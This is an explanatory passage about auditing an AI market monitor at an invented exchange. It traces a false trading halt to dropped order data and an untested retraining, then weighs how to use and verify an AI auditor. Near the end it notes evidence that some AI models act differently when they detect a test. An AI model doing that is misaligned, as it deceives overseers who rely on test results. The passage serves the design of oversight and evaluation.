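| 10:41:00 | Price $40.00, 40,000 shares in nearby buy orders, score 0.3% |
| 10:42:00 | Price $39.92, 9,000 shares, score 1.1% |
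| 10:43:00 | Price $39.84, 8,000 shares, score 2.6%, trading halted |
| 10:43:40 | Duty officer opens the alert |
| 10:44:50 | Duty officer extends the halt to ten minutes and enters "buyers gone" as the reason |
| 10:53:00 | Stock reopens by auction at $39.80 |

The auditors compare these figures with the order-matching system's record, which shows buy orders for 38,000 shares at 10:43, not 8,000. The buyers were still in the market, but a fault in the connection to the monitor had dropped most of their orders from its data.

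They then run the model three times to separate the data fault from any fault in the model.

| Model version | Order data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2, in use that day | As the monitor received them | 2.6% |
| 4.2 | Corrected | 0.4% |
| 4.1, the previous version | As the monitor received them | 1.4% |

The first run reproduces the score in the log, so the records are complete enough to trust. The second shows that correct data would not have caused a halt. More surprisingly, the third shows that the old version would have let trading continue despite the bad data. According to the change log, developers had retrained the model two weeks earlier, which made it more sensitive to missing buy orders. A manager had approved the retrained model, version 4.2, as a routine recalibration, so nobody had repeated the test with faulty data.

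The exchange had a safeguard against bad data, which suspends the monitor's power to halt trading when two independent feeds disagree. But the safeguard compared only prices, which were correct.

The duty officer did not catch the error either and extended the halt from two minutes to ten. The officer's approval was not an independent check, because the screen took its order data from the same faulty connection.

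The auditors classify the Calder Pumps halt as false, although nobody can prove that the stock would not have crashed in those ten minutes. They record their reasons: the order book was close to normal, the price had moved only 0.4%, and the stock reopened 0.1% below its last price. They also search the logs for other stocks that used the same connection and find 12 with missing orders. The highest score among those 12 was 1.8%, so a slightly larger fault could have halted at least one more stock.

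The measurable harm was small. Investors usually trade about 60,000 of the company's shares in ten minutes, worth $2.4 million, and a 0.1% price difference on that amount is $2,400. This estimate excludes harm to anyone who urgently needed cash or had to adjust a related position.

According to the finding, the dropped orders caused the halt, and they were able to do so because of the untested retraining. The exchange answers to the regulator for both. It can make a claim against the supplier of the connection under their contract, and the manager who approved version 4.2 has to explain the decision. The exchange returns to version 4.1 until the new version passes its tests, adds order quantities to the comparison of feeds, and gives the duty officer data directly from the matching system. The auditors then replay the morning with the fault still present to check that the repaired system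 lets trading continue.

This investigation was quick because the log contained what the auditors needed. The consortium's workshop on novel uses of AI proposed a similar process for firms, in which they identify the type of failure, look for the signals that reveal it, establish the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and then apply controls they chose in advance. An exchange that decides on the minimum evidence before launch will know what to store.

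### Using AI to check the monitor

An AI auditor would be more useful for reviewing the 49 million decisions that the invented exchange's monitor makes each year, which are too many for any human team, than for reviewing the halts. People can review the 5,000 halts a year themselves. If each one takes a person half an hour, the work takes 2,500 hours a year, or roughly one and a half full-time jobs.

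Those decisions include the missed events, which for the invented monitor are about 20 disorderly falls a year. If these are among 50,000 near misses, a random sample of 200 would have a 92% chance of containing none of them. An AI auditor could examine all 50,000, but a simple search for large price falls without a halt would also find many of the 20. The AI is more useful for then explaining why no alarm came, by comparing orders, news, system messages and staff notes.

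The auditor may make the same errors as the monitor, though. If both have the 5% error rate assumed earlier and their errors are independent, the auditor misses 245 of the 4,900 false halts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it misses about 2,570, and its report makes the monitor look much better than it is. The danger is greatest if both use the same language model to read the news.

To measure how often the AI auditor catches the monitor's mistakes, the exchange can have people choose 100 cases in which they know the monitor was wrong and mix them with the ordinary cases the auditor reviews. If the auditor finds 90, its true detection rate on such cases is probably between 82% and 95%. The planted cases should include kinds of error that neither AI has seen before, and the people preparing them should not use the auditor's own model to write them.

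A test may also give the wrong result if the model can detect that it is being tested. Breeden mentions evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use. This matters most when the monitor or the auditor contains a language model, so replayed cases should look the same to it as live ones, including their format and time stamps.

A third AI added to check the second would itself need checking, so at some point people have to check the results with methods that don't depend on a model. They can compare the audit's list of halts with the exchange's official record, confirm that the thresholds match the approved ones, and investigate a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's conclusions first. The AI auditor should not be able to change the monitor or label the monitor's training data, because an error the two share could then pass into the monitor's next version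 with the auditor's approval.
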